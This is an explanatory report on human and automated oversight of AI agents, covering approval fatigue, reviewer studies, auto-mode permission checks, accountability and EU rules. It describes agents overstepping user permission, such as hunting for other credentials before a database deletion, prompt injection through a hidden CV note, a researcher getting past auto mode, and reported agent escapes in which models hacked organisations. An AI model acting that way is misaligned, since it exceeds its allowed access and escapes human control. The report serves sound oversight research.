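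The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that has since replaced most of Claude Code's prompts by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but part of it may occur because people who click through prompts quickly also see more of them.

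Auto mode also caught almost every command that testers caught. Testers had approved most of the commands it blocked (800), and they refused only six of the 116 that got past it, or about 5%. Using these testers as a backup for auto mode would have added almost nothing, although someone who saw only a few prompts a day might pay closer attention.

Anthropic also found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. The high approval rate alone doesn't show that people review carelessly, because most prompts are for safe commands and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The rejection rate suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because someone can reject a good plan when they want something different.

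Anthropic separately analyzed real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The real sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Users in those sessions chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval on for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The analysis also covered only flagged sessions,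 so its percentages don't apply to all sessions.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. But the experiment compared auto mode with typical clicking, not with an engineer carefully reading one important change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

When auto mode launched in March, the software developer Simon Willison, an outside critic, was unconvinced by AI-based protection against hidden instructions because a model may not give the same answer every time (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In August, he accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation.

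### What independent studies found

No independent team seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but several have measured how well people review agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent defect that they missed in the other two. The researchers had warned the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

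Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure would tell a manager little. Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

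People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing it. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and whether the silent defect came before or after a visible failure made no difference overall.

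People did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed each action before it ran blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

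This rate is probably high because there were only 18 prompts and each described an action in plain language. It may also understate how well people judged the actions, since some of the overreach was harmless. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

A longer record of the agent's work doesn't necessarily help people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using a web-browsing agent. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster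 with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The paper's three studies had only 12 participants each.

Deliberate deception is even harder to notice. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had manipulated, for example through a note hidden in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% noticed, although three-quarters had felt confident they could spot such risks. Warnings worked better if they interrupted the task and gave people a quick way to check.

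The tasks differ too much for these rates to be compared directly. People were probably also more alert in the laboratory than they would be at work, because errors were so common. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, and over a third of the assistant's actions were overreach. A clerk who sees one wrong refund in 50 has much less reason to keep checking.

### Why reviewers get worse with practice

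Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Reviewers' attention can fade within hours, as the drop from 17% to 5% suggests. Their skill fades more slowly, sometimes over several years. A clerk who settled refunds herself would know which courier marks parcels as delivered a day early. After a year of approving the agent's decisions, she may have forgotten, and a clerk who joined later would never have learned it. The evidence for this loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so the loss is less certain for agents.

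People adapted to search engines, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are different. They say a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The evidence on adaptation is mixed. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than newcomers, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people with more experience of agents caught no more defects than those with less.

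Reviewers can also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms, such as the risk scores some judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant. Most of the evidence suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies expected of them. Green argues that such policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security and making it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm.

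He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. His evidence predates AI agents, but the demand for evidence applies to them too. For example, a shop that treats its clerk's approval as a safeguard should know roughly how many wrong refunds she stops.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

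Review can also add errors. Suppose an agent decides 900 of 1,000 refund requests correctly. A clerk reviewing its decisions corrects 39 of the 100 mistakes but wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions, which adds 45 new mistakes. The shop ends up with 894 correct decisions, six fewer than without her. As the agent improves, the clerk has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to wrongly overrule.

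*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

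Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to collect the data from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The shortfall was smaller when people and AI divided the work than when both did the same part, though this is only a correlation.

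These are averages over many kinds of task, including writing and diagnosis, and few of the experiments resemble supervising an agent. The experiments also measure average quality, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. A clerk who makes the shop's ordinary refund decisions slightly worse might still be the only one to notice that the agent is about to email the whole customer list to a stranger.

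### What a review is worth

Whether a review pays can be put as a simple sum. It is worth doing if

cost of the review < chance of harm × share of harm the reviewer catches × size of the loss

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, so the average loss is $5 per action. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions saves an average of $0.68 per review, and one who catches 89% saves $4.45. If a clerk costs the shop $30 an hour, her review saves more than it costs only if it takes less than about 80 seconds at the lower catch rate, or less than about nine minutes at the higher one.

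By this calculation, even a distracted reviewer can be worth having, because a six-second glance costs 5 cents and saves 68 cents. But $4.32 of the original $5 risk remains, and a shop that believes its clerk has dealt with the risk may give the agent more freedom than it otherwise would.

The value of a review also depends on the other safeguards in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six of 1,053 commands that auto mode would have missed. As a second check after auto mode, each review would have been worth about 3 cents, or three seconds of the clerk's time.

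The sum leaves out the cost of wrongly refused actions and the harm to people outside the company. It also gives a loss that would bankrupt the shop the same weight as many small losses with the same total, though a business might reasonably pay much more than the average loss to avoid bankruptcy. The sum is still useful for comparing ways to improve oversight, because each changes a different part of it.

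### Asking about fewer actions

The usual remedy for approval fatigue is *selective escalation*, in which the agent or an automated check sends only the uncertain or risky actions to a person. If the actions that reach the clerk have a 1 in 50 chance of causing the $5,000 loss instead of 1 in 1,000, each review prevents an average of $13.60 in losses, even at a detection rate of 13.6%.

Sending fewer actions to a human reviewer can also be safer, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which modelled a reviewer who gets tired but did not test real reviewers. Suppose a clerk who must approve every action catches 5% of the dangerous ones. If the system showed her only a few actions, including half of the dangerous ones, and she still caught 17% of the dangerous ones she saw, she would stop 8.5% of all the dangerous actions. Attackers could exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore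 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with prompts.

Escalation only works if risky actions can be told apart from safe ones, so weak discrimination severely limits it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refunds are wrong and the shop sends the clerk the 200 in which the agent is least confident. With perfect discrimination, those 200 would include all 100 mistakes. At 0.57, the figure for the most accurate agent on GAIA, they would include only about 27, compared with 20 if the shop picked at random. For the clerk to see 90 of the mistakes, the shop would have to send her about 850 refunds, or about 590 even if discrimination were 0.79. These estimates assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong refunds follow bell curves of equal width.

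Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's, presumably because the second system gave better signals about where it had failed.

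People can also misjudge a case that the system was right to escalate. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions and escalated ten, including all seven that went too far, but people blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. That was no better than when they reviewed every action, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone.

Under selective escalation, people still have to decide the hard cases and choose the escalation threshold. They also need to check a random sample of the actions the system didn't escalate, because otherwise no one would find out what it misses.

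### Reviewing plans

When an agent submits a plan first, the reviewer makes one substantial decision before any damage is done, instead of 50 small ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that handled everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. People who could edit the plan and step in while the agent carried it out were able to repair flawed plans and fix errors.

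But they sometimes made good plans worse, and plausible plans led them to trust the agent when it was wrong. Being involved also took considerable mental effort and left them less confident in their decisions. The study came out in February 2025, and newer models probably write better plans, which would leave fewer flaws to find but could make the remaining ones harder to see.

Reviewing a plan works best for checking whether the agent has interpreted the goal correctly. The clerk could see that the plan counts 30 days from the order date and tell the agent to use the delivery date, but the plan wouldn't show her that the agent will open the wrong customer's record at step 12. Someone or something still has to check that the agent's actions match the plan.

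### Limits and undo buttons

Limited permissions and reversible actions reduce the harm an error does, instead of relying on someone to spot it. If the shop can cancel any payment for 48 hours, a $5,000 loss might become $50 of a clerk's time. The average loss per action would drop from $5 to 5 cents, and at a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewing a payment before it is made would prevent less than a cent of loss on average. The shop could then replace approval with a daily audit, as long as the clerk checks each payment within its 48 hours.

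Making an agent's actions reversible is the most dependable remedy where it is possible, because it works even if both the agent and the reviewer make a mistake. PocketOS would have lost very little if Railway had delayed the deletion. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read or a password that has leaked. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people know which requests to check most carefully.

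Someone also has to set the limits, and people are reluctant to commit themselves in advance. Yan asked one group to choose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. The "never" rules worked every time, but when the assistant asked, people approved two-thirds of the overreach, and the group blocked only about 40% of it overall. A company can avoid some of this by having an administrator set firm limits for everyone, which leaves people to handle the exceptions.

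### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code's reviewer worked when auto mode launched. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, went ahead without a check. A model made a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest, leaning towards blocking. If that decision was to block, the model reconsidered the action more carefully. If it still blocked the action, the agent had to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person took over.

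The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and neither can instructions hidden in a web page. The PocketOS incident began when an agent got a login error and searched for other credentials, a pattern the checking model is supposed to block.

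Its miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do. It missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in the August experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping and blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission.

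*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on tasks with an obvious purpose but instructions that deliberately left open how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up over a third of the actions in the test. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. After a trial with Apollo Research, a safety organisation, auto mode's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

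Hidden instructions are a separate risk. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran without any check, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that an outside researcher had found a way past auto mode, and concluded that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox.

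Automated review therefore seems better at catching obvious dangers than people who approve actions out of habit, but it can't determine what the user meant. People still have to specify what the agent may do, decide uncertain cases, audit the actions that the automated review allows, and review the high-stakes changes that Anthropic excludes from its recommendation.

These remaining jobs are the kind Bainbridge worried about. They are difficult, and because they are rare, the person doing them gets little practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep reviewers capable, most of them untested on agents. Companies can plant known errors and give a reviewer a break or more training when she misses them. They can also have people regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the AI's work. Planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance,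 and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge employees. A clerk who expects to be judged this way may start refusing valid refunds to be safe.

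## Who answers for an agent's actions

When a wrong refusal gets past both the agent and the clerk, the customer wants someone to explain it and compensate her. *Causal responsibility* concerns what made the harm happen. *Legal liability* means having to pay compensation or face a penalty. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and put it right. *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, describes accountability as being able to identify who must justify decisions, monitor them and remedy any harm.

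Causation, legal liability and accountability can fall on different parties. The deletion at PocketOS had several causes, and only some were the company's own doing. Liability would depend on contracts and local law. But the car rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so its founder was accountable to them for all of the harm they suffered, including the part he hadn't caused, and owed them an explanation and a repair.

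### An agent that makes fewer mistakes than anyone

Suppose a public agency decides 10,000 disability benefit claims a year. Its best officials get 5% wrong, and an AI agent gets 1% wrong. Would a person still need to answer for the agent's decisions?

Someone would still have to answer for the agent's actions, because 100 claims a year would go wrong. An agent has no money of its own to pay those claimants and no job to lose. Even if it never made a mistake, claimants couldn't know that from a refusal letter, and they would need someone to show them how the rules applied to their case.

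But a person can answer for a decision without making it. The agency's director can order back payments, publish the rules and switch the agent off without reading any of the claims. The example therefore supports having a person answer for the agent, but it doesn't settle whether a person should approve each decision.

### Arguments for keeping decisions human

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, base their case for permanent human control on risk:

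1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance could override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit, while semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
4. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and people should always keep some control.

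To support the first premise, they reviewed research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security grow with autonomy, as do some benefits. They analyzed foreseeable harms and did not count accidents. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

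This argument rests on risk, so strong enough evidence of safety could in principle defeat it. A low average error rate would not be enough, because the second premise is about the worst case. The paper is also unclear about which agents the argument rules out. One of its tables classes any agent that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. The version in the text is narrower and easier to defend. It adds the condition about going beyond set limits, which would exclude a coding agent in a sandbox.

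Pope Leo's argument depends much less on risk. On October 30, 2026, he told AI experts at the Vatican that some decisions must never be delegated, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. Together, his speech and the encyclical suggest this argument:

1. AI systems have no conscience and cannot bear responsibility for consequences.
2. Someone on a target list or in a border-control database risks being "reduced to a mere data point", in the wording quoted by Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*.
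3. Automated systems do not know compassion, mercy or the hope that people can change.
4. If nobody bears responsibility for a judgment, the people it excludes find it hard to object.
5. Therefore, decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

None of these premises is about accuracy, so making the agent more accurate would not answer the argument. But the first and fourth require only that someone be accountable, and that could be the director of the benefits agency. The third is the main reason for a person to make the decision rather than only answer for it. It is most persuasive where facts alone don't determine the right answer, as in deciding whether a prisoner has changed enough to deserve early release. An error rate means little there, because people disagree about what counts as an error. The premise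 is less persuasive for a benefit that everyone who meets fixed conditions is legally entitled to.

The conclusion is also imprecise, because refusing to delegate a decision is stricter than keeping it under oversight. An official who signs hundreds of recommendations a day might meet the oversight requirement on paper.

### The cost of keeping a person in charge

If the benefits agency gave the claims back to its officials, it would make 400 more wrong decisions a year. Losing her income hurts a disabled person just as much whether an official or an agent made the mistake. Anyone who wants officials to decide the claims has to justify the harm to those 400 people.

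One possible reason to have officials decide benefits claims is that they at least consider the claimants as people. But an agency could use an agent for first decisions and let claimants appeal to a person, which would preserve most of the gain in accuracy. This compromise fails when a decision is irreversible. Someone killed by a missile strike cannot appeal, so the case for a human decision is much stronger for missile strikes than for benefits.

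An organisation can also answer for an agent without approving every action it takes. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each action, so she sets out in advance its rules, the values it should respect and the cases it must pass to her. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises the instructions.

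Baum and colleagues argue that the research leader must still answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This duty is moral and differs from blame. If the agent reveals a colleague's unpublished results, she owes him an explanation even if her instructions were sensible. Their proposal requires detailed instructions, though, because she has to spell out many of the group's unwritten rules that a human assistant would pick up from training and conversation.

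### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also push the blame onto a supervisor who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots had to take over. Two of the three had spent most of their careers in aircraft that pilots monitor more than they fly. One pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. Eventually the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started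 again.

American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall and that the operators in her cases made mistakes. She objects that responsibility had stayed with the pilots even though people and machines had come to share control.

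A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the driver might face charges. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed that job to require watching for hours for a rare failure, which people do badly.

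Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a loan-servicing agent that wrongly freezes accounts with the approval of a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day. The study argues that the company still answers for the freezes, and that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that its oversight failed. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), people who carry responsibility need the freedom to decide as well as a reason to fear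 punishment. People in a moral crumple zone fear punishment but lack that freedom. A shop should therefore check whether its refund clerk had the information, time and authority to stop the payment before it blames her.

A company might also try to blame the agent. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that rules which treat agents as if they decide or understand things can shift responsibility to the agents, which cannot bear it. It recommends *strict liability*, under which a company is liable without proof that it was careless, so it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Pope Leo objects to legal personhood for AI systems on similar grounds, saying it could leave people who are harmed facing a "faceless entity".

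### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement discounts. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

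Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. In February 2024, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

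The Air Canada case was a small claim, the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, if an airline is liable for what its chatbot tells customers about refunds, it could hardly avoid liability for an agent that wrongly refuses one. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly would have a better defence than Air Canada, because the ruling was based on a lack of care.

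Strict liability would remove that defence, and the EU is extending it to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. Member states must bring the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal files, but not data used for professional purposes. A European company that lost its business database as PocketOS did would have to rely on its contracts or other laws.

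### What the EU requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse outputs, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

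Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for, not on how autonomous it is. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore normally fall under Article 14, while the refund agent and most coding agents would not.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for these uses on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected.

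The Act requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and no test for measuring it. Providers must state how accurate a high-risk system is, but not how accurate the person checking it is. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act sets no standard for how well they check. The delayed standards may eventually fill this gap. For now, a company could give a reviewer a stop button, training and formal authority without ever finding out whether she notices mistakes.

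### Rights to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies can fully automate decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. These rules may therefore still apply when a company adds a clerk who nearly always follows the agent.

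In 2025 the same court heard the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the outcome. Finding that out is similar to running the kettle request with and without the clerk's note, and it doesn't require anyone to describe what happened inside the model.

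Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a decision's main elements and the role a high-risk system played in it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right may be hard to use before December 2027.

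### A framework written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends training the people who approve these actions and auditing whether their oversight works.

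This fits the evidence on reviewers better than a general demand for a person in the loop, because it has companies choose a few important decisions and check how well people handle them. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer should catch either. Green's proposal would go further by requiring agencies to show evidence of effective oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

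### Agents that left their tests

The European Commission may soon have to decide who answers for agents that nobody meant to release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

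These cases fall under the Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, which already apply, and not under Article 14. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of their yearly sales. Their most likely defence is the Act's exemption for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models that are already on sale, so the first dispute may be over whether it applied to these agents.

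## What keeps organisations from using agents at scale

An agent can pass its tests and meet every legal requirement, yet never spread beyond the team that first tried it. A company that tells a survey it has "adopted" agents may be in any of three situations. In a *trial*, a few people use the agent on selected work, and the company could stop without disrupting anything. For example, a shop might run its refund agent on 50 old requests. In *production*, customers or staff depend on what the agent does, as when it settles 50 real refunds a day. In *use at scale*, the agent handles most of the suitable work across several teams or sites, such as every refund in 12 countries.

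### What adoption surveys count

Surveys of agent use give figures from 5% to 79%. In May 2025, the consultancy PwC found that 79% of companies had adopted agents "in some capacity", which includes trials, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic AI poised for progress in 2026*. Ellison's *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them* cites data from the technology company Cisco, in which 85% of large companies were piloting agents and 5% had them in production. But in *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of 740 senior leaders by the software vendor ChapsVision, 51% reported agents in live production. Both the 5% and the 51% refer to agents in production, so the difference probably comes from who answered and what they counted as an agent.

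Official statistics have better samples, but most of them cover AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey with about 117,000 responses. The table compares its results with Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), figures from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (2026), which did cover agents.

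| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | US businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% (32% weighted by employment) |
| Statistics Canada | 9,251 Canadian businesses, April to May 2026 | AI used to produce goods or deliver services in the past year | 19.2% |
| ONS | UK businesses with at least 10 employees, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | about 35% |
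| McKinsey | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more, May to June 2026 | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| McKinsey | 1,035 people at smaller organisations | The same | 22% |

The US figure stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Only about one business in ten responded to the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

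Small changes in the wording of a survey question can have a large effect on the reported rate of AI use. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that the reported share of manufacturers using AI rose from about 5% to 12%.

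Survey results also depend on whether the survey counts firms or people. Imagine ten firms, one with 910 employees that uses AI and nine with ten employees each that don't. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workforce is at a firm that does. Allen found the same effect in real data from late 2025. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, while 78% of the workforce was at a firm that had, and 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

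Few official figures cover agents specifically. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a UK government survey of 3,500 businesses, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. The interviews took place in early 2025, so the share is probably much higher now.

McKinsey's figures are the most useful for judging scale, although its respondents decided for themselves what counted as "scaling". The share of respondents at large organisations who reported scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller ones hardly changed. No single function came close to 40%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Many of the large organisations that are scaling agents may therefore use them widely in one department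 and hardly at all in the others.

Most businesses that use AI of any kind also make limited use of it. Only 10% of the UK businesses that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively, and 57% of the US firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

### Two famous failure rates

Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune article, stated in its headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The article covered *The GenAI Divide*, a study by the NANDA initiative at MIT's Media Lab. Another Fortune article (2025) describes how stock market investors took the study as evidence against AI as a whole, although that was not quite its conclusion.

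The study drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. On those figures, about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% that didn't successfully put a tool into production had never run a pilot.

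The study also reported that about 67% of projects with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with about 33% of internal projects. No mix of the two gives a success rate of 25%, let alone 5%, so the researchers must have used more than one definition of success. They measured financial returns only six months after the pilot and acknowledged that this may be too soon for complex systems.

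The 95% figure is also weak evidence about agents, because most of the tools in the study were not agents. The researchers attributed it to tools that forgot corrections and needed the same background information every time, and recommended agents with memory instead. NANDA develops infrastructure for such agents, so it had an interest in that conclusion.

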